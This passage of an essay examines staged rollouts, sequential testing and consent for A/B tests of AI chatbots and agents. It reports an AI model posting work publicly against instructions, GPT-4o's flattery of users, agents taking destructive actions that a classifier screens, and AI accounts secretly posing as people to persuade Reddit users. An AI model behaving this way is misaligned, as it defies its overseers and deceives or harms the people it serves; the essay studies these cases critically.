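Some effects are easy to reverse, such as deleting a file that has a backup, but others spread before anyone can act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that posted its work on a public site against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already built on the work.

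Effects on people are the hardest to reverse, and developers can't tell from server logs whether they have gone away. The chess students who relied on their tutor were still behind weeks after they lost access to it. Withdrawing a version can also hurt people who have become attached to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the safer GPT-5, some users told the company they felt as if they had lost a friend.

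### Widening exposure in steps

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn, then running more than 5,000 experiments a year, increases a new version's share of users. The usual steps are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. If q is the share of users who get the new version, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest at q = 1/2. LinkedIn therefore keeps the test at 50% for at least a week to measure the effect, and uses the smaller steps only to limit damage.

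At each early step, a program estimates the risk of moving to the next one:

risk = |δ| × r × q,

where δ is the relative change in a metric among the users the new version affects, r is the share of all users it affects, and q is the proposed share in treatment. If a change cuts visits by 4% among half of LinkedIn's users, moving to 10% carries a risk of 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2% of all visits. The program recommends the step if the risk is below a limit that the people responsible for the metric have chosen. Xu and colleagues also set minimum values for r and q, because otherwise a terrible experience for a handful of people would count as almost nothing.

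Two of the program's rules make sense for a website but not for a safety decision. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, the program recommends expanding the change to more users anyway. It also allows a 20% chance of passing a change that is too risky, compared with a 1% chance of blocking an acceptable one, because LinkedIn has other systems that catch bad experiments quickly. A test with little power to detect a harm will usually produce inconclusive data, and both rules then lead the company to expose more people.

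Microsoft combines these steps with groups of users called rings. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, recommend running a separate A/B test in each ring before moving to the next:

| Ring | Users | Time | Main condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | No bug that moves a guardrail metric by more than about 10% |
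| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same, and no fall in use of the product |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | No harm to guardrails or the deciding metrics |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Evidence that the change works |

Xia and colleagues examined several months of Microsoft Office app rollouts in 2018. In the two staff rings, 35% of rollouts significantly moved a guardrail metric, and 79% of those did so within three days. This is good evidence that small early groups catch large faults before they reach customers. But if a harm affects one user in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a ring of 1,000 employees will contain no cases of it.

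### Checking the results every day

People in a test are exposed to any fault until the test stops, so *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) recommends looking for faults in real time. With the usual statistics, repeated checks raise the rate of false alarms. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions are the same. A company that checks once and treats any p-value below 0.05 as an alarm gets a false alarm in 5% of tests of harmless changes. If it checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first alarm, the rate is about 19%.

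The false alarm rate rises because the measured difference between two identical versions drifts up and down by chance as data come in, and each extra look is another opportunity to see it at an extreme. With no limit on the number of looks, the chance of a false alarm reaches 100% (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015, *Always Valid Inference*). In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022), Netflix engineers simulated 100 A/B tests of identical versions and checked the results after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. Two standard statistical tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations.

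A false alarm on a guardrail is at least a mistake in the cautious direction. Checking the deciding metric repeatedly is more dangerous, because a company that stops the test as soon as the new version is ahead will launch many versions that are no better than the old one.

Johari and colleagues solve this with always-valid p-values. If the versions don't differ, and T is the moment at which the company stops, an always-valid p-value satisfies

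P(p_T ≤ s) ≤ s for every s between 0 and 1,

whatever rule the company uses to choose T. The company can look after every user and stop whenever it likes, and its false alarm rate stays below 5%. One way to get such a p-value is the mixture sequential probability ratio test:

1. After each observation, the program calculates how many times more likely the data so far would be if the effect were θ than if it were zero.
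2. It averages this ratio over a range of plausible effects θ, which gives a number Λ.
3. It raises the alarm if Λ reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of α = 5%.

If the versions are identical, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, so the games wouldn't be fair.

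This freedom makes the alarm less sensitive. With normally distributed data and a bell-shaped range of plausible effects, the estimate must be at least about three standard errors from zero to trigger the alarm, compared with 1.96 for a single look. Detecting a small effect can therefore take nearly twice as many users. Large effects trigger the alarm very early, which helps a company limit damage.

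Netflix uses a sequential test of this general kind on new versions of its apps. In one case, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in about 11 seconds. In another, videos took longer to start, and the test detected the delay in about 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. In their simulated tests of identical versions, the sequential test gave no false alarms.

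Their test also checks, for every length of delay, whether the share of videos that start within that time has fallen. Comparing averages isn't enough, because an average can stay the same while the longest delays get worse, and a slower start matters most to people whose connections are already slow. The check helps find harm concentrated in a minority, but rare harm is still hard to find. A fault that affects one start in 1,000 changes these shares by at most 0.001. Measuring a difference to within 0.001 takes about 8.8 million observations per arm, by the paper's formula for a single look at the data.

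### How much harm occurs before a test stops

The harm done before the company withdraws a version is roughly

users exposed × harm rate × time to detection,

where the last term also has to include the time the company takes to decide and to carry out the rollback.

Suppose the Netflix test had 100,000 active viewers in the treatment group and the bug caused each of them an average of 0.01 failed starts a minute, or 1,000 failures a minute in total. There would be about 180 failures if the bug were detected after 11 seconds and 30,000 if it were detected after 30 minutes, but in both cases the worst outcome for a viewer would be missing a film that evening.

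ChatGPT's flattery is a slower case. About four days passed between the end of the April 2025 rollout and the end of the rollback, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If the update seriously harmed one user in a million each day (an invented rate), the total is

500,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) × 4 = 2,000 people.

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. After users complained about the April update, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. A milder fault can do more total harm if it stays in place longer. Suppose that GG harmed a tenth as many people per day as the April update, but stayed in place until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default about 100 days later. GG would then have harmed 5,000 people, two and a half times as many as the April update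 in its four days.

Exposing fewer users also helps less than the formula suggests, because a smaller group takes longer to produce enough cases to trigger an alarm. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmed each day, and the company stops the test after 20 reports. Reaching 20 reports takes two days with 100,000 users and about half an hour with 10 million, but 20 people are harmed either way.

The size of the test matters a great deal if reports arrive late. If each case takes 30 days to come to light, the smaller test harms about 320 people before it stops and the larger one about 30,000. But the smaller test limits the harm only if the company keeps it small for those 30 days. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 old LinkedIn experiments through their program, the ones it did not block typically reached the 50% step after 12 days. With another week at 50%, a new version would be ready for everyone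 in under three weeks, before the first report of a harm that takes 30 days to come to light.

### The argument for iterative deployment

AI companies also use limited exposure to justify releasing models whose risks they don't fully understand. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which calls this approach iterative deployment, argues that nobody can predict from theory and laboratory tests how a model will fail once people use it, so it is safer to release a series of gradually more capable models, watch what happens, and use the lessons from each to protect users of the next. It argues that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it expects AI to improve step by step instead of in one jump.

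OpenAI's best example is from 2026, when it gave a small group of its staff closely watched access to a model that could work for very long periods without supervision. They observed failures that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also began monitoring whole sessions, since a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even if each looks harmless. It then restored limited access.

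The GPT-4o update is often given as a second example because real use showed that the model flattered people, but the problem became obvious only after OpenAI had released the update to everyone. Before that, the update had done well in an A/B test on a small number of users.

Relying on rollback assumes that somebody will notice the harm soon and that the company can then undo it. Flattery was easy to notice because users could post a ridiculous compliment online. A private mental health crisis is much harder to see, and the person in it may be the last to report that the chatbot is at fault. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases show that the company's monitoring could miss serious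 harm, though they don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or which version was responsible.

OpenAI understood within two days that the April update was too flattering, but it took longer to address users' distress. Altman received the first strange emails in March, and the model that pushed back more firmly against delusions became the default in August. The company learned of both problems from deployment, but people kept using models with the second problem for five months.

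OpenAI could only partly undo the harm, even in the software itself. It kept GG because rolling back further would have lost that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The same trade-off will arise whenever an update improves several things and damages one. A rollback also requires a good earlier version, and a company that has been training on user approval for months may not have a recent one.

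Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects that the company's post favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That standard excludes delayed harms and most rare ones, which seldom produce incontrovertible evidence. The post presents OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, as too cautious. Brundage replies that OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually, so the cautious approach was itself iterative deployment (The Decoder).

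Brundage's point about GPT-2 is persuasive because learning from use doesn't require a fast or wide release. OpenAI's post also says that for models with unacceptable risks, the company may test in secure settings, restrict access to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. The argument for iterative deployment supports small, monitored releases when harm is visible, quick and reversible. If the harm may be permanent, the company needs evidence from another source before it exposes anyone.

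### Agents that act before anyone can stop them

An AI agent can mistakenly email a client, spend money or delete a database in seconds. Early stopping limits the number of such mistakes but can't prevent the first one, even with a detection time of 11 seconds. If a single mistake could be serious, something has to check the action before the agent takes it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026 the company began replacing these requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. An ordinary A/B test could have compared the two systems by counting deleted databases and leaked files in each arm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that avoided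 such harm.

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

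The testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they approved more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

These results are strong evidence that people click through repeated requests without reading them. Claude Code's users also approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. But the 13.6% figure may not apply to them. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them less careful, and they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often its classifier blocked safe commands in the study.

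The same post compares real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. An action the user could fully reverse on their own machine scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10.

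These figures concern real damage, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Looking only at flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 30 contain serious harm, and all 30 are flagged. If the safety systems flag 500 manual sessions but 1,250 auto sessions, perhaps because auto sessions run longer, then serious harm appears in 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions.

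The experiment is therefore the better evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do. It can't measure how often such commands arise in real work, or how much damage they do when they get through. A randomised test on live users could measure both, but each dangerous command that got through might destroy a user's database.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice makes sense because people are more attentive when a decision is rare and substantial. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Before it tests a new agent, a company can also make some actions reversible or limit their effects, for instance by delaying outgoing emails for ten minutes, copying files before the agent deletes them, or capping the agent's spending.

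### Volunteers and simulated users

Another way to limit ordinary users' exposure to a bad change is to have volunteers test it first, as in OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase. Volunteers know they are trying something unfinished, which matters for consent, and they give more detailed feedback than most users. If they can also compare responses with each other, they may spot flattery that isolated users in an A/B test would miss.

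But volunteers are rarely typical. In 2017 Microsoft tested a new default view in the Android version of Word that made documents easier to edit on a phone. Most volunteers who sent feedback liked it. The A/B test within the same ring showed that engagement had risen only among the 30% or so who created or edited documents, and had fallen among the rest, who only read them. Users also switched away from the default view within five seconds 13% more often, and Microsoft redesigned the feature.

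Random assignment among the volunteers corrected the impression that the feedback had given, but it can't add people who never volunteered. If one user in 1,000 is susceptible to a harm, and these users are a fifth as likely as other users to join an early test, 100,000 volunteers will include about 20 of them instead of 100. With a companion chatbot, the bias could go the other way, because the most attached users may be the most eager to try a new version.

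Companies can avoid exposing people to an untested change by asking language models to play the users. In the simplest version, a program gives the model a user's characteristics, shows it either the old or the new product, and records its response. Repeating this thousands of times costs little and harms nobody. But the average difference between responses to the old and new products is the effect on the language model, which may not match the effect on people.

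*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), by researchers at the music service Spotify, studies when simulated and human results would match. It treats the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one and uses the same two assumptions as the surrogate index. Here, surrogacy means that the simulated response captures the version's whole effect on people, and comparability means that simulated and human responses are related in the new test as they were in the earlier human data.

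When applied to past tests by the news site Upworthy, the raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. A true gain of 10 clicks per 1,000 visitors, for example, would have appeared as a gain of about four. Adjusting the responses with human data closed the gap. Averaging several simulated responses per person also helps because it reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between models and people.

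Persson and colleagues conclude that a test on simulated users is "correct only by assumption", whereas randomly assigning real people makes a test correct by design. They add that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful. For safety, that means new kinds of harm. To learn how simulated distress relates to real distress, a company needs data on people who were distressed, and it won't have that data for a new harm. Simulated users, like replayed conversations, can still expose bad answers before a launch, but they can't show whether someone who received one would later lose a job, leave a partner or stop taking medication.

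## Consent and ethical review

Simulated users can't fully replace real ones, so AI companies still test new versions on customers who don't know they are in a test. The seventh premise is that the company may expose these people to a new version without asking. Keeping a test small and easy to stop limits how many people it can harm, but it doesn't give the company the right to include them.

University researchers usually explain the study to participants, get each person's agreement, and submit their plan to an ethics board before they start. Companies do none of this for most A/B tests.

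### What an ethics board checks

In 1972, the American public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men for decades without treating them. Two years later, Congress created the basis for the present US system of ethical review. Researchers now submit their plans to an institutional review board. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule set out the board's membership and duties.

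A review board must have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The members check that the study's risks are as low as possible and that the expected benefits and knowledge justify them. They also check that the researchers choose participants fairly, protect their privacy and take extra care with vulnerable people such as children. Finally, they check that participants can give informed consent, meaning they know the study's purpose, procedures and risks, and can refuse to take part or leave.

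An ethics review board may waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must explain the study to participants afterwards (debriefing). "Minimal risk" means that harm is no more likely or serious than in daily life or a routine examination. Many A/B tests would probably meet this definition.

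Most A/B tests never reach an ethics board, for two reasons. The Common Rule covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or pay for, so it doesn't apply to a company that tests its own product with its own money. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a team that only wants to know whether its users prefer shorter answers can say it is improving a product. Similarly, in medicine, small changes to usual care may count as quality improvement, and random assignment alone doesn't necessarily turn an evaluation into research, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*.

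A psychologist who wants to ask 50 students about their mood usually has to submit the plan to an ethics board, but a company doesn't have to do so before changing how its chatbot talks to 100 million people about their moods. The reasons for this difference have nothing to do with risk.

Even when a board reviews a platform test, it may decide on grounds unrelated to the test's effect on people. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment that used Meta's A/B testing platform to compare COVID-19 vaccination ads in six countries. The University of Texas board exempted the experiment, and the researchers didn't seek consent, because they saw only aggregate statistics. Limiting researchers to aggregate statistics protects people's data, but it doesn't protect chatbot users from harmful advice.

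### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts.

Facebook ran two experiments at the same time. In one, a program hid each post containing positive words with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's account number. In the other, it did the same to posts containing negative words. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. For example, positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so if a treated user lost 10% of the positive posts, the matching control user lost 4.68% of all posts.

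About 155,000 people in each group posted something that week. Among those who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest changes were about 0.02 standard deviations. A study with groups this large can detect changes about half that size, so these tiny effects were probably real.

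The experiment counted words, so it can't show how anyone felt. Its averages also can't show whether someone with depression had a much worse week. The only selection criterion the paper mentions is viewing Facebook in English.

According to the paper, users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they created their accounts. But users could not have learned from that policy that Facebook would hide their friends' cheerful posts to study the effect. Hancock worked at Cornell University and Guillory was a graduate student there at the time, but the university's review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

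After a public outcry, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop academics from using the data. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Although everyone involved could cite a rule in their defense, no research ethics board had weighed the risk to users.

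There was a reasonable case for Facebook's experiment. Earlier observational studies had disagreed about whether friends' happy posts made people feel worse about their own lives or friends' gloomy posts lowered their mood. Only Facebook could settle the question with a large randomised test. The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer, who defended the experiment in *Nature* with five other ethicists, still thought the researchers should have voluntarily sought review by an ethics board and debriefed the users.

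### AI persuaders on Reddit

A decade later, researchers at the University of Zurich went further by testing AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView without telling its members or volunteer moderators. On this Reddit forum, which has nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

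Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system randomly assigned each new post to one of three versions. The generic version replied to the post alone. The personalised version also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third was fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best one, and an account posted it after a delay. The researchers say they reviewed every comment for harm.

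Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the fine-tuned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The comparison with humans wasn't randomised. The researchers also dropped the 55% of posts that people later deleted, which could distort the results if the replies influenced whether people deleted their posts.

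Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the study, and the researchers learned very little from it. With the remaining 478 posts split equally among three groups, the study could reliably detect a difference between the personalised and generic versions only if it was at least about 12 percentage points. The observed difference was about one point. A review board could have calculated the smallest detectable difference before the study began and asked whether the profiling was worth it.

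In April 2025 the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them.

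The researchers said the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokeswoman quoted in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) said the committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. The committee had also given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

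According to the moderators, the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee now plans a stricter process that includes talking to online communities before a study starts.

The damage may have extended beyond the people who received AI replies. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. A gentler alternative was to use a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, as OpenAI had done to test how persuasive its models were. This deceived no one because OpenAI didn't post anything, but it couldn't show how people react in real arguments.

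### Meyer's argument for testing without consent

Meyer (2015) argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* that people are often more suspicious of a randomised test than of giving everyone one of its versions untested. Meyer considers this a mistake and coined the term "A/B illusion" for it.

Her favourite example is an employer who wonders whether workers would save more for retirement if a letter told them how much colleagues their age were saving. The employer could send the new letter to everyone or keep sending the old one, and few people would object to either. If savings then rose, nobody would know whether the letter was the reason. The employer could find out by sending each letter to a random half of the staff, but announcing the experiment in advance would change how people responded.

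The argument has four premises:

1. The company may give everyone the old version without asking.
2. The company may give everyone the new version without asking.
3. Each person in the test gets one of these two versions, so nobody is treated in a way that would have been wrong outside the test.
4. The company doesn't know which version is better, and the test will help it find out.

If all four conditions hold, there seems to be little reason for the test to need more consent than a launch. A company that launches the change without testing it may deserve more criticism than one that tests it, because it exposes everyone to a change whose effects it could have measured.

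Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, defends only low-risk tests meant to learn how a product affects the people who use it. Meyer argues that the people who bear the risk should also stand to benefit, and that a company may skip consent only if asking would spoil the results, not because asking is inconvenient. Meyer also favours review by people outside the project and debriefing afterwards. If a company learns something important from a test and decides not to act on it, it may have to tell its users.

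The fourth premise makes the ethics of a test depend on its statistics. Suppose a new version has a 10% chance of harming one user in 10,000, and the company has 100 million users. An untested launch would harm an expected 1,000 people. A test on one million users would harm an expected 10. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting the harm, and the company launches whenever it detects nothing, the total is

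10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 9,900 = 208 people.

That is a strong case for testing. But if the company doesn't measure the harm, it will launch the version anyway, and the expected total is 1,000 again. The company then can't justify the risk to the first million users by what it will learn about safety, because the test can't provide that information.

### Where the argument fails

The Zurich study isn't a case of the A/B illusion, because the researchers had no right to post AI comments on the forum at all. Meyer's argument applies only to treatments that researchers may give to everyone, so it doesn't justify showing the comments to some users.

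Deception usually undermines the argument in the same way. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid revealed that it had told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm had predicted the opposite. Meyer and her co-author thought the outrage over this was misguided. OkCupid didn't know how well its algorithm worked and had good reason to check. But it could hardly have justified showing everyone false scores, so it needed a separate defence for showing them to a few people. The equivalent for an AI company would be letting customers choose a model and secretly giving some of them a different one.

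It is less clear when a company may test a deliberately worse version on users. It may do so only if it could acceptably give that version to everyone. A company may therefore make its website slightly slower for a few users to learn how much speed matters, but it may not give a random 1% of users worse advice about overdoses. Researchers who want to know how flattery or emotional warmth affects people can recruit volunteers, as OpenAI and MIT did for their month-long trial of ChatGPT.

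The presence of vulnerable users doesn't by itself rule out an A/B test. Meyer replies that if a group is vulnerable, an untested launch should worry us at least as much as a test. That is a good answer to someone who objects only to the test, but it doesn't help the company if the new version would be unacceptable for those users either way.

The largest gap in the argument, which Meyer acknowledges, is that sometimes the company should not launch the new version at all. Facebook should not use its News Feed to tilt an election, for example, so it should not A/B test how well that works. Other products, such as new drugs, have a high enough chance of serious harm that society requires trials in small groups before any general release, and people in those trials know they are taking part. An AI company that assumes it may release any model to everyone is therefore assuming most of what critics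 dispute.

The third premise also leaves out a difference between a launch and a test. When a company launches a change, journalists can write about it and users can compare experiences, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Someone in a hidden test may think they are imagining the change or have done something wrong. Meyer praises the game company Riot Games for being open about its tests. A public list of current experiments would make hidden changes easier to recognise.

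### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer and colleagues tested the A/B illusion in surveys published in 2019. In one scenario, a hospital wants its staff to follow safety rules and can print them on badges or on posters. Each participant judged only one plan: badges for everyone, posters for everyone, or a randomised test of the two. People consistently rated the test as less appropriate than either policy, as Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) explains. The same happened when a doctor chose between two drugs known only as A and B, although participants had no obvious reason to prefer either drug.

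Many participants complained that nobody had asked for consent to the test. But fewer than 1% raised consent when a leader imposed an untested policy on everyone, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. This may be because people assume a leader who picks a policy already knows it works.

*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) reports six studies of corporate experiments that support nearly the opposite conclusion. When people found all the policies being tested acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, but less than to the policy itself.

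Part of the disagreement is about how to compare the ratings. Suppose half the participants give badges 5 points and posters 2, and the other half do the reverse, so each policy averages 3.5. If all participants give the experiment 2 points because it might expose people to the policy they rated lower, it appears less popular than both policies, even though nobody rated it below their own least favourite. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) reports that correcting for this removed the effect in all seven scenarios it tested, out of nine in the original paper.

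Later studies haven't settled the dispute. A 2020 follow-up by Meyer's group found that people often rated an experiment below the policies it compared, even when they approved of both. In 2023, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis tested whether the effect held more widely and published the results as *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the study had asked people to rate long descriptions of hospitals on six dimensions each, which may have worn out their attention. If so, the lack of an effect in that study would be very weak evidence against experiment aversion.

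Some people probably dislike experiments as such, in some settings. It is uncertain how common this is, and testing hospital badges is very different from testing a chatbot that discusses somebody's marriage. Both sides would agree that the public finds a test unacceptable when one of its versions is unacceptable. That finding is more useful to an AI company, which can ask people about the worst version in a planned test before running it.

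### The Claude Code plan test

Before Claude Code makes a large change to a program, it can write a plan for the user to approve. In March 2026 Anthropic tested cutting these plans to 40 lines for a few thousand paying users, without telling them. One of them complained publicly about the hidden change to a tool they paid for. The engineer responsible replied in public, and Anthropic ended the test early.

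Meyer's argument answers part of this complaint. Anthropic may decide how long the plans are, and it could have shortened them for everybody. It did something very similar in April, when the instruction to write shorter answers lowered the tool's quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it with a new model after several weeks of internal testing, then withdrew it four days later. Nobody had consented to that change either. A test on a few thousand people would have exposed far fewer users and might have caught the problem.

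Users supervise a coding agent most carefully when they review its plans, which they reject far more often than individual permission requests. If a test shortens these plans and one leaves out a step that the user would have rejected, the agent may change their code in a way they never knowingly approved. The risk is modest for most users, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but it is a good reason to tell them about the test.

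Anthropic would have lost little by telling users about the test, since anyone could see that the plans had become shorter. It could have shown a notice and let people switch back. If it then compared everyone by the version it first assigned them, including those who switched, the groups would still be random. If 20% of the treatment group switched back, the measured effect would shrink to about 80% of its full size, and the test would need 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many users. Even if half switched back, it would need four times as many, which a company with millions of customers can easily provide.

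Anthropic had already shown that notifying users of changes was practical. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, explained the change within the product and let users reverse it. Most kept the new default, but enough complained that Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April.

Getting consent from the people in a test doesn't protect everyone the test affects. Anthropic meant its April price test to reach only a few new sign-ups, but it changed the public price list and documentation for all visitors, which its head of growth later called a mistake. Willison (2026), who already had a subscription and was not in the test, describes in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* losing an hour to the confusion and wondering whether to keep teaching people to use a tool they might not be able to afford.

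### The law in December 2026

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires consent for an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot. The EU's AI Act comes closest, in its rules for real-world tests of high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit.

Under Article 60, a company that wants to test such a system before it goes on the market must get a national authority to approve its test plan. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. The company must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires the company to get informed consent beforehand and keep a dated record of it. People must be told the test's purpose, conditions and expected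 length, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. Some law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement.

The Act's consent rules rarely apply to A/B tests of a general chatbot, because such a chatbot isn't usually on the high-risk list and the tests normally compare versions of a product that is already on sale. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A separate part of the Act bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, even if the company calls the system an experiment.

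EU data protection law governs the use of personal data in a test, not the random assignment. A company needs a legal basis for using the data, and consent is one of six. Many companies rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their interests against their users' and generally gives users a right to object. Data about health or political opinions has stronger protection. If the use of data is likely to pose a high risk, the company must assess the risks in advance.

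An experiment can affect privacy even if the company collects no new kind of data, as *Privacy and A/B Experiments* (Felten, 2015) argues about the Facebook case. For example, a company that gives random users a warmer chatbot can learn what sort of person stays up late talking to it, then look for similar people among its other customers. In the Zurich case, SWI swissinfo.ch reported that the canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users. The commissioner first had to find out whether the university or individual researchers were responsible.

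The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include a harmful secret test. Maryland applies the federal rules on human-subjects research to all such research in the state, whoever funds it, though a company could still argue that a product test isn't research.

Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019. The bill would prohibit online services with more than 100 million users from dividing people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. It would also require these companies to disclose their experiments regularly and set up independent review boards. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but Congress didn't pass any of the three versions.

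Asking users to consent to every test would probably protect them less than it seems. Users of a large platform would soon approve the requests without reading them, as the paid testers in Anthropic's auto mode study did with requests to run dangerous commands.

### Which tests need review

A more workable rule is to let most tests go ahead and send a few to a board. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a review of research methods, considers most platform A/B tests to be of minimal risk. It recommends consent or debriefing for tests that involve sensitive topics, deception or manipulation. Four triggers cover most of the cases in which an AI company should stop and ask someone outside the project:

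| Trigger | A test it would catch | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable serious harm | A model that staff suspect of encouraging delusions | Someone has to foresee the harm |
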